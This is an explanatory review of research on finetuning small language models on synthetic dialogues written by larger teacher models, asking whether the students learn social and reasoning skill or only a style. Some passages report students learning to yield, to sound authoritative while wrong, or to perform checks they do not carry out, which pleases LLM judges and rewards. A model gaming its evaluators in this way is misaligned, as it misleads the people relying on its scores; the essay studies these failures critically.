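# Finetuning language models on synthetic dialogues: telling learned interaction style from learned skill

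## How models are trained on generated conversations and how their social ability is scored

Developers often teach a small language model (the student) to converse by finetuning it on conversations that a larger model (the teacher) wrote. In these synthetic dialogues, the teacher plays out a negotiation, an apology or a request for a favour, usually with another model. The method is cheap, and the student often scores higher afterwards on tests of persuasion and cooperation. It is harder to tell whether the student has learned a new skill or only a way of talking that judges and conversation partners reward.

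An experiment in *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell learned style from learned skill. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on conversations generated by GPT-4-turbo. They tested it on SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social tasks in which a judge model rates from 0 to 10 how fully a speaker achieved its goal. Finetuning raised the model's average score from 7.24 to 7.81 when it talked to a copy of itself, but lowered it from 7.70 to 7.53 when it talked to GPT-4o. From the transcripts, the researchers found that weaker models tend to repeat their demands stubbornly, and that finetuning made the model "more communicative". They attributed the lower score with GPT-4o to the model having become "persuadable".

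The student may have learned to negotiate, or it may have learned to give way. Two speakers who both give way will tend to give each other what they want. The rating for the relationship between the speakers rose in both settings (from 1.94 to 3.05 in self-chat and from 2.49 to 2.78 with GPT-4o), which we would expect under either explanation. The fall of 0.17 comes from a single test run without an error estimate, so it is weak evidence.

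Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on demonstrations from the 27-billion-parameter model of the same family, and its goal rating over 450 SOTOPIA conversations rose from 4.33 to 4.84. They also tested the model without finetuning but with an added instruction to avoid unnecessary turns and use concise language while pursuing its goal, and it scored 4.69. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (3.90 to 4.77 for the untrained model, 4.20 to 5.19 with the added instruction, 4.36 to 5.32 after finetuning). These results do not establish that most of the gain came from wording, because the instruction also mentions the model's goal, and with a Llama model as partner it lowered the rating from 4.99 to 4.68.

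### From scenario to training pair

Much of this work follows a method that Wang, Yu and colleagues set out in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024). They first drew keywords about social life from existing datasets and prompted GPT-4 to turn them into scenarios in which two characters each have a goal hidden from the other. In their example, Sam wants to persuade Mia to come on a trip, and Mia has already declined once.

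Two copies of GPT-4 then played the characters, taking turns. The researchers generated 100 such tasks per round of training and ran each with ten different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated how far each speaker had reached its goal, and the researchers kept only the conversations that scored above a threshold. Finally, they split each conversation into single turns and made each turn a training pair. The input was everything the speaker could see at that moment (the scenario, its own goal and the history so far), and the response was what it did next.

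The student learns from these pairs by supervised finetuning (SFT). Write $x$ for the input and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the teacher's response, a token being a word or a piece of one. The student, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability in the light of the input and the tokens before it. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make this sum over the training set $D$ as small as possible:

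$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss falls whenever the student puts more probability on the exact token that the teacher wrote next. It has no term for the goal, the partner's reaction, or the quality of the deal. The outcome enters only through the filter, which selects whole conversations, so a successful seller's thanks and compliments go into the training set along with the price that closed the sale. The student can learn manners from this loss, but it can also learn something closer to bargaining, because to predict the price well it must in some way keep track of the goal and the last offer.

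Gong and colleagues collected their demonstrations by letting the 27B teacher talk to the untrained student. They kept the 956 conversations (out of 1,129 attempts) that ran to completion and computed the loss only on the teacher's 5,680 turns. A known weakness of SFT is that the student trains on histories the teacher produced but later has to continue from its own. To address this, they also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the replies and the teacher scores each token. The goal rating reached 4.96, slightly above plain SFT.

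Another common step is preference training. Here the student sees two responses to the same history $h$, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid h)}\right)$$

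where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this step, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, in each case relative to where the student started.

The result depends heavily on who chooses the pairs. Ma and colleagues took conversations in which their finetuned student scored below 7 on its goal and asked GPT-4o to find the turn that went wrong. They restarted each conversation from just before that turn five times and kept the best continuation. GPT-4o then picked the stretch that made the difference, which was three turns long in 89% of cases, and DPO compared whole stretches instead of single responses. Training on 1,019 such pairs raised the goal rating to 8.56 in self-chat and 8.13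 against GPT-4o, reversing the earlier fall.

To find the bad turn, GPT-4o was instructed to look for one that matters to the goal and could serve it better, but also for one that leaves room to "warm up the relationship". A continuation was preferred if either its goal rating or its relationship rating was higher. The model may therefore have learned only warmth from some pairs.

### Style and skill

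Interaction style is how a speaker talks regardless of the facts of the case: tone, length, hedging, and readiness to agree or to insist. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines style in nearly the same way, as the attributes of a text that are largely independent of its content. Skill is the ability to reach the outcome that the facts require, and to reach a different outcome when the facts differ. An experimenter can therefore test for skill by changing the facts and checking whether the behaviour changes with them.

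*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks like buying an antique chair from someone who is asking $100. Suppose the buyer can pay at most $80, and the seller would accept $75 in one version of the task but won't go below $90 in another. A skilled buyer gets the chair in the first version and walks away in the second. A buyer with an agreeable style, meaning a habit of accepting or yielding whether or not the partner is right, reaches a friendly agreement in both versions and overspends in the second.

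A third version is needed because a buyer that just repeats "$80, final offer" does fine in the first two. In the third, the buyer may spend $95 and the seller still wants $90, so this buyer loses a deal it should have made. That shows it has an overconfident style, meaning that it asserts things firmly whether or not they are right.

Some behaviours can be either skill or style, depending on when they occur. Asking a clarifying question about the budget, for example, is part of a skill if the model does it only when nobody has mentioned the budget, and then uses the answer. If it asks in every conversation, even when the first line gives the budget, the question is a mannerism, although a judge who sees only one transcript may not notice. Zhou and colleagues observed similar behaviour in GPT-4, which restated what its partner had said before answering. They call this active listening, a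 recognised communication skill, but also say that GPT-4 always did it. By the definition above, that makes it style, even if it sometimes prevents a misunderstanding.

Gong and colleagues nearly separated style from skill in training by using two helper models to revise the student model's turns. The expression specialist could shorten a turn but had to preserve its intent, facts and commitments. The strategy specialist could change the intent, for instance by accepting a constraint or offering a different arrangement. Students trained only on the shortened turns reached a goal rating of 5.33, compared with 5.07 for those trained only on the changed strategies. On the hardest scenarios, the students trained on shortened turns scored lower, at 3.80 compared with 3.96.

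This result isn't enough to conclude that wording matters more than strategy. The intervals overlap, the two students trained on different numbers of turns, and nobody verified that the shortened turns kept their meaning. In both cases, the 27B teacher also scored the student's own tokens on the turns used for training, so either student could have learned some of the teacher's strategy, regardless of which specialist was used.

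### The SOTOPIA environment

All the experiments above used SOTOPIA for their main scores. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked them by hand. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see each other's profiles except for the secrets, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. Whatever their relationship, neither character sees the other's goal. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns.

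A judge then rates each speaker on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the speaker reached its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
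| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses, short-term and long-term |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the speaker let private information slip |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |

The judge is normally a language model (an LLM judge) with the rubric in its prompt. It reads the finished transcript and both speakers' goals, then gives each rating as a whole number with a written justification. The original study used GPT-4. Across 200 conversations, GPT-4's ratings of model speakers correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for goals but only 0.22 for secrets. Wang and colleagues later found that GPT-4 overrates models trained specifically for these tasks. Many papers also report an overall score, which is the unweighted average of the seven ratings even though their ranges differ.

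Style can affect these ratings directly. A pleasant speaker that gives way may well earn a higher relationship rating without achieving any of its goals. The believability rubric offsets this slightly because its criteria include whether the speaker is too polite for the situation or repeats the other's words without reason.

The ratings have also become training targets. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, where the reward combines the scores from all seven dimensions. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) includes one model trained on several dimensions and another trained on goal completion alone. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain manner of speaking, this training reinforces it in the student.

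The partner model plays the other character. Careful studies keep it fixed so that a change in the score comes from the student. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the partner, and Gong and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3.5-4B. In Ma and colleagues' self-chat figures, a change could come from either speaker, because finetuning changed both at once.

A model's score depends heavily on its conversation partner. Gong and colleagues' untrained student scored 4.99 instead of 4.33 when its partner was Llama-3.1-8B, a bigger rise than SFT produced. With the same untrained model in both roles, the score was 4.33 in one of their set-ups and 4.58 in another, which suggests that a gain of a quarter of a point means little by itself. Zhou and colleagues noticed early on that a weak partner lowers the score of the model it talks to, and a partner that gives in easily should raise it. *SocialRL*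 (2026) therefore reports results against four different partners.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. When Gong and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges, the untrained student received 4.33 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 4.24 from GLM-5.2 and 3.08 from Kimi K2.6, although all three ranked the four methods in the same order. On newer tasks, goal ratings can cluster near the top of the scale. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports goal ratings of 9.12 for GPT-4o and 9.61 for the much more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, but the success rates it verified differ more.

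### How generated conversations differ from human ones

A student model may pick up its teacher's manner. On SOTOPIA's hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the teacher, GPT-4, used 45.5 words per turn, while people used 16.8. When the two talked to each other, people also scored higher on achieving their goals, at 5.95 against 4.85. Part of the difference came from bargaining. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454 and could only go up from there, while a human buyer opened at $400.

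In the largest comparison, Ivey and colleagues assembled 100,000 paired dialogues from WildChat, a corpus of real conversations between people and chatbots. They gave a model the person's first message and the chatbot's answer and asked it to write the person's next message. They compared its text with the real reply on 21 measures, from utterance length and parts of speech to politeness. In their main test of nine models, the correlations were low throughout, and the choice of model made little difference.

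That result needs careful interpretation, because predicting a stranger's next message is hard for anyone. When twelve of the researchers tried the task, they did clearly better than the models only on syntax, and no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. The models came closest to matching people who already write like models, politely, at length and with few typos.

The models differed more from people in deciding when to stop. In the sample of 2,000 conversations, 62% of the real users had sent no further message, while the models carried on in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases. The best model predicted the endings with an F1 score of 0.21 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.55 for a coin toss and 0.60 for the human annotators. Training on such transcripts gives a student model few examples of a conversation ending because one side wants to stop.

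In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month at Stanford trying to train models to imitate Reddit users. They ran the same reinforcement learning procedure once on 10,000 synthetic replies and once on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding the model for producing replies similar to the reference reply. The reward rose steadily with the synthetic replies but barely moved with the real ones.

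They then measured how predictable each kind of text was to Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset. Replies by GPT-4o-mini, a different company's model, fell in the same narrow band of high probability as Qwen's own output. Human replies covered a much wider and less probable range, and included things the models hardly ever wrote, such as open mockery of the original post. This is one project with one reward, and the account gives no error estimates for its curves. But it suggests one way a training score could rise while the student only gets better at producing text to which models already assign high probability.

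*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compares TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4, with transcripts of real conversations in families, in classrooms and between adult friends. Vocabulary matched fairly well, but sentence structure did not. Fragments without a predicate ("over there", "mm-hm") made up 31% to 46% of real utterances but at most 5% of synthetic ones, except in conversations with simulated two-year-olds, where they made up 30%. Utterances with two or more predicates made up 9% to 27% of the real data and 51% to 83% of the synthetic data.

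Each turn in the synthetic conversations was also closer in meaning to the one before, with similarity scores of 0.38 to 0.49, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 in real conversations. Real speakers stray from the point more and make more grammatical errors.

Bunzeck and Padovani also ran a small pilot relevant to how easily finetuning changes such features. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5% of the training examples they had built from real family transcripts and had it write 250 new dialogues. Of its utterances, 39.4% were fragments and 8.6% were complex, both close to the real figures for young children. The researchers have not yet tested whether these dialogues make sense as conversations.

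## The view that the student mainly learns the teacher's style

The idea that a student mostly learns its teacher's style goes back to the first imitations of ChatGPT, in early 2023. Several groups finetuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the results looked excellent for the price. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the field concluded that open models would soon catch up with commercial ones.

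In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024; first version May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether this was true. They finetuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The largest part of the data was about 50,000 conversations that users posted on ShareGPT. These conversations aren't fully synthetic, because people wrote the user's side, but the training was ordinary SFT on ChatGPT's side.

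About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the workers' did. The researchers had left out coding prompts because crowd workers can't check code reliably.

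On four tests with answer keys, however, the students did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes did worse. The tests covered exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), facts from Wikipedia (Natural Questions), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval). In one comparison on Natural Questions, finetuning lowered the 13B model's score from 20% to 15% and the 7B model's from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

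As the amount of data increased, the crowd's ratings levelled off early, and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both.

To find out what the students had learned instead, the researchers compared each answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. To get a rough upper limit, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first.

| Measure | LLaMA before finetuning | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
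|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By 20 million tokens the students had the full authoritative tone, and with more data their use of lists came close to ChatGPT's. In one example, a user asks how a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the student's is wrong throughout. For example, the student claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

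Gudibande and colleagues explain this by saying that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, on perhaps a thousand times more text than they used for finetuning, and that finetuning mainly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. They also warn, as others had before them, that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student doesn't know, the student may learn to guess. The benchmark results fit their explanation, but the experiments don't test it directly.

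### Why style might come first

A second explanation is that the teacher's style stays much the same across the training data while the facts differ from one example to the next, so a small model with limited capacity learns the style first.

A simple calculation shows why repetition matters. Take $N$ training examples and split the loss on each into a part for style tokens, $\ell_i^{\text{sty}}$, and a part for content tokens, $\ell_i^{\text{con}}$. Suppose that all responses share one style, so that the style parts have the same gradient $s$. Suppose also that the content is different each time, so that the content gradients $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are at right angles to one another and to $s$. Let all these vectors have length $g$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,(N s + \sum_j c_j)$, and to a first approximation the losses change by

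$$\Delta \ell_i^{\text{sty}} = -\eta N g^2, \qquad \Delta \ell_i^{\text{con}} = -\eta g^2.$$

With 1,000 examples, the style loss at first falls 1,000 times as fast as the content loss. Real gradients are never this regular, but the style loss should still fall faster at first.

Style's advantage over content doesn't last. If the student gives a token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, which shrinks towards zero as the student learns to predict the phrase with near certainty. The student should then learn the content too, unless training stops first or the student lacks the capacity or background knowledge for it.

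The calculation also gives more reason to doubt that the student learns isolated facts than to doubt that it learns skills. If a thousand bargaining examples all follow one rule, such as never paying more than the limit, the gradients for that rule can add up just as those for a warm greeting do. But this requires the student to already represent limits and offers in some common form, which a small model may not do.

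There is good evidence that the student learns style quickly. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions in a tone suited to a voice assistant. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles and then rephrase the answers as speech. With only 100 of these pairs, over 90% of the student's answers met their standard for a conversational tone in most training set-ups. At their batch size, five passes over 100 pairs come to about 16 weight updates. Without finetuning, the model kept failing to meet the standard even though its instructions asked for that tone. Using more than 1,000 pairs added little, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned at almost the same rate.

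Marquardt and Brule, of the company Restack, measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, a crude measure of how conversational a text is, based on the length of its words and sentences. They checked content by comparing each answer's overall meaning with that of the expected answer and found no decline, but this comparison can easily miss a wrong date. The result is still useful for judging the experiments on social tasks. If Gong and colleagues' student learned tone about as fast from each turn as Marquardt and Brule's model did from each answer, it would have had most of the teacher's tone after the first 2% of its 5,680 turns.

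A more direct test of the mechanism comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They worked with 8-billion-parameter Llama models learning to use software tools. To find the text that repeats whatever the request, they took 1% of the training data and shuffled it, so that each response followed someone else's request. They finetuned a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs. For each token $y_k$ in the properly matched data, they then compared the loss under the copy, $l_s$, with the loss under the original model, $l_o$:

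$$LD(y_k) = l_s(y_k) - l_o(y_k)$$

If the difference is zero or negative, the token is boilerplate. A phrase like "Based on the user's request" is just as easy to predict after the wrong request, but the name of the right tool is harder to predict. This distinction is close to the one between style and skill.

Ye and colleagues then finetuned the models with a loss that gives more weight to whichever group of tokens the student currently predicts worse, usually the tokens that depend on the request. The average over four benchmarks rose from 52.5 with plain SFT to 59.3 for Llama 3, and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1. The largest gains were on a benchmark of unfamiliar tools, where Llama 3 rose from 14.0 to 27.8 and Llama 3.1 from 19.5 to 32.0. Using hand-written patterns to separate formatting from other text gave worse results than plain SFT, so the benefit depends on finding the right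 tokens.

These gains support the idea that repeated text interferes with learning the rest. They are also evidence against limited capacity as the cause, since models of the same size learned more from the same data once the weights changed. The boilerplate in these experiments was mostly format and stock phrases, and nobody has run the same test on friendliness or confidence in a negotiation.

Some proponents go further and argue that learning a style can damage what the student already knew. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports such damage after finetuning on another model's outputs, but tentatively attributes it to the student having to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A small amount of training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance, so the knowledge was still there. Similarly, *How to Fine-Tune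 a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes learning the teacher's style as generally harmless for a base model but a problem for a reasoning model that already has its own style.

### A failed attempt to teach good habits

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to teach very small models the habits of checking their answers, admitting uncertainty and responding to feedback. Each of the 1,085 training examples passed through four stages: Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth, GLM-5 supplied rigour, MiniMax M2.7 supplied criticism, and GLM-5 wrote the final version. The first student was Qwen3-0.6B.

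Sadasivan had already drafted a paper around two large gains when a second check, before publication, showed that both were false. One was a rise from 14.6% to 29.9% on HumanEval, where a program checks the student's code. The other was a 33.9-point rise in a judge's score for how well the model handled uncertainty.

When answers in the coding test were limited to 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 14.6% and the student 29.9%, so finetuning appeared to have doubled the model's coding ability. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the untrained model scored 36.0% and the student 28.0%. Sadasivan attributes the false gain to the student's habit of writing long passages of reasoning before its code. But the short limit seems to have mainly cut off the untrained model's answers, since only the untrained model scored higher with more tokens. Finetuning may have taught the student to finish sooner.

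The 8-point loss at the longer limit is less certain. It amounts to 13 of 164 problems, and its standard error is about 5 points if we treat the two runs as independent.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged answers to 500 test cases. In the first round, it judged the two models with different prompts and counted the student's hedging phrases as evidence of good calibration whether or not they fitted the case. With identical prompts and settings, the untrained model scored 12.39 out of 25 and the student scored 12.07.

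Another test, closer to dialogue, measured how often a model found the right answer after being told in a scripted conversation that its first answer was wrong. The untrained model did so in 10.5% of cases and the student in 7.5%. The student had learned to write things like "let me reconsider", but it was no better at correcting its answers.

Sadasivan then moved to larger students. Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 83.5% to 67.7% on a revised test, and training more of its weights lowered the score further, to 62.8%. These drops clearly happened because 89% of the teachers' responses were essays instead of code, so the student answered coding questions with essays about code.

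The next experiment avoided this problem. It trained Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, on correct answers about French cooking, first with SFT and then with DPO. Each of 100 new questions had a checklist of three to five facts that a good answer must contain. On average, the model included 45.2% of these facts before finetuning and 37.9% after. The training answers contained the right facts, such as the temperature at which a beurre blanc is at risk (88°C), and they all had the same warm openings, headings and teaching tone.

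Sadasivan considers this the most direct evidence that a uniform style pushes out content. The proposed explanation, which Sadasivan acknowledges is a hypothesis, is that training shifts the model's attention towards style, so that it can no longer retrieve facts it still stores. Testing this would require training a second student on the same facts in varied styles to see whether the loss disappeared. The drop also has no error estimate, and the DPO stage may have caused some of it.

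The same Gemma model shows that tone can be almost unrelated to correctness. Before any finetuning, it answered 58 of 100 cooking questions correctly and 42 incorrectly. It stated 53 of the correct answers firmly (91.4%) and 38 of the wrong ones (90.5%). The synthetic data can't have caused this overconfident style, because the model already had it.

Two further attempts did not change the model's weights. Sadasivan weakened selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, but none of five variants improved the model's habits without doing harm. The other attempt used a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. It scored 0.683 in cross-validation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.516 on 193 new questions.

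One author did all this work, on models of at most 2.3 billion parameters. Outside the coding tests, it depends heavily on other language models. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the cooking checklists and also served as judge in the later experiments. None of the tests involves a partner with goals of its own. The study is most useful for the false gains it documents, since anyone who had stopped at the first evaluation would have reported a large improvement in skill.

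### What distilled reasoning looks like

Two studies from 2026 found a similar gap in students that learn to write out their reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's worked answers to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, scored on the most common of 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. A judge instructed to ignore tone and confidence then checked each step of the reasoning. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

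A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their origin found the same order, with error rates of 27.4% before finetuning, 40.7% after and 2.4% for the teacher. By the judge's count, errors rose even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after finetuning. They rose most, from 31.1% to 61.8%, in steps where the model proposed or weighed a diagnosis.

The higher accuracy came mostly from questions on which the student had been close to the right answer. Finetuning turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones, and in 123 of them the correct option had been the runner-up. So the student became better at choosing between answers it was already giving. It also wrote arguments in an expert's form but with claims it couldn't support.

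Jiang and colleagues don't think style explains everything. The gap remained when they rewrote the steps in a different tone. The finetuned student was also less committed to an answer before it began to reason, so its reasoning wasn't just a justification for an answer chosen in advance. They don't identify the cause.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found that students learned to write long reasoning but not when the length was useful. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes longer reasoning for problems that take people more time, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the two. For six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.34, below the 0.53 of comparable models without this training. The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as those models.

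Their average accuracy nevertheless rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so they did not reason worse overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that SFT causes the problem by giving filler and decisive steps the same weight. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with the gains Ye and colleagues got from changing the weights.

Learning a new style can raise a student's score even on tests marked against an answer key, provided the student already has the skill. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions to maths problems, and its average score over five benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 64.0. When the ten solutions were laid out properly but ended in wrong answers, the average still reached 62.6. When the examples gave only the final answer, it fell to 8.3. Increasing the number of examples to 2,500 per problem set brought no steady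 improvement.

A model can't learn mathematics from ten wrong solutions, so it must have known most of it already, and finetuning got it to set out its work step by step. Lippmann and Yang (2025) similarly report in *Style over Substance* that students did about as well when some of the reasoning patterns they copied led to wrong answers. The wrong answers in both cases show that the student didn't need the teacher's content, although working step by step is arguably part of being good at mathematics, and so more than a style.

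### Whether poor data or small models explain the failures

One could object that these students were too small or their data too poor. Sadasivan's students were small, though those trained for SOTOPIA were larger, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The base models in the Gudibande study date from 2019 and early 2023, and current models of the same size contain much more knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data.

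Size doesn't account for everything. In the medical study, the share of wrong steps rose by about 20 percentage points for the 8B student, 6 for a 14B student and 8 for a 32B student. The effect is smaller in the larger models but shows no sign of disappearing. The same kind of training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a weaker model, from 48.6% to 67.6% and lowered its share of wrong steps from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think this student lacked basic competence in the task and got it from the teacher's examples. They think the student most at risk is one good enough to sound like an expert but without the knowledge to get the details right.

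The maths results depend on the base model in a different way. Ten examples barely helped DeepSeek-Math-7B (from 9.9 to 10.2 over six benchmarks) and gave Qwen2.5-32B only 4 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 23. This makes sense if the examples draw out a skill that the model has but doesn't yet show, since a weak model has little skill to draw out and a strong one may already show it.

The complaint about data is stronger. It clearly holds for the student that learned to write essays about code, though not for the cooking experiment, where the training answers were correct. Other students have gained from small, well-chosen datasets. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues report a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) is also consistent with models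 learning more than style. Its researchers tried to measure how much of what alignment training adds is superficial, and found that a large part is, but not all. The rest involved reasoning and using context.

The best evidence for the data explanation comes from Gudibande and colleagues themselves, who found that imitation worked much better when the examples matched the test. Besides the broad mix of conversations, they trained students on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples modelled on Natural Questions. These examples raised the 13B model's score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%, while the broad data lowered it to 15%. On news summaries, its score rose from 27.3 to 33.6 with data for that task and to 30.7 with the broad data.

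Some of this may again be style. Answers to Natural Questions are scored by exact match, so learning to chat can lower a student's score, and learning to answer briefly can raise it, without any change in what the student knows. The researchers suspect that the conversational training data clashed with the format of the benchmarks. Even so, the result limits how widely their conclusion can be applied. Dialogues generated for social tasks resemble the 6,000 matched examples more than the broad mix, because they cover the same kind of situation as the test. Bargaining is harder to cover with examples, since each new partner may have a different limit and the student has to work out how to respond to it.

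## The view that conversational habits are part of the skill

Some conversational habits can affect whether an answer is right, although copying ChatGPT's numbered lists does not. A speaker who objects to a wrong solution, checks a claim or considers the problem from the partner's side may reach an answer that a more compliant speaker would miss. On this view, these habits are ways of getting the right answer, so a student model that learns them from synthetic dialogues is learning to do the task.

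The position paper *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning* (2026) argues in broad terms that speakers must negotiate, clear up misunderstandings and criticise one another to reach a good shared outcome. It also argues that a model can think more clearly by internalising these exchanges.

This view is plausible because a language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so writing a remark like "that gives 20, but we need 32" can lead it to abandon an approach that isn't working. A compliment also becomes part of the text, but it carries no information about the arithmetic. But writing the words of a check isn't enough. Sadasivan's student model learned to write "let me reconsider" without getting any better at correcting itself.

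If this view is correct, a student trained on these habits should answer more questions correctly on tests with an answer key. It should also use the habits only when they are needed.

### Collaborative Reasoner

*Collaborative Reasoner* (Ni, Desai and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most direct attempt to teach such habits. It turns problems with known answers into conversations in which two agents discuss a problem over several turns and must agree on one solution. To do well, they must reject wrong solutions and convince each other of the right one.

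The first version, from April 2025, used five sets of problems, listed in Meta's *Advancing AI systems through progress in perception, localization, and reasoning* (2025). MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. ExploreToM and HiToM contain questions about what characters in a story know or believe.

*Meta AI Introduces Collaborative Reasoner (Coral)* (2025), a news summary of the project, describes three metrics. Agreement correctness measures whether the two agents converge on the correct solution. For single turns, persuasiveness measures an agent's ability to influence its partner, and assertiveness measures its ability to maintain its own position.

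The simplest formulas that fit these descriptions start from the answer each agent currently favours. For $N$ conversations, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two agents' final answers in conversation $i$, and let $y_i$ be the answer in the key. Then

$$\text{agreement correctness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the other two metrics, count the exchanges in which the agents start with different answers:

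$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{\text{exchanges after which the partner adopts the agent's answer}}{\text{exchanges that start in disagreement}}$$

$$\text{assertiveness} = \frac{\text{exchanges after which the agent keeps its own answer}}{\text{exchanges that start in disagreement}}$$

Suppose the agents disagree 100 times, one of them is right each time, and the agent we are scoring is right 60 times. If it never changes its mind, its assertiveness is 100%, but it should have given way in 40 of those cases. If it always recognises the better answer, its assertiveness is 60%. Higher assertiveness is therefore not always better, and a rise in assertiveness or persuasiveness is evidence only that behaviour has changed. Agreement correctness is a checked outcome, although a pair can also raise it just by agreeing more often.

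To produce training data, Ni and colleagues had one model play both sides of the conversation. At each turn the model generates several possible replies, each of which can branch into further replies. An automatic filter then compares the answer each reply supports with the correct one. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis of Collaborative Reasoner*, a commentary by a consulting company, replies that lead towards the right answer become the preferred responses and those that lead to wrong answers become the rejected ones. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO.

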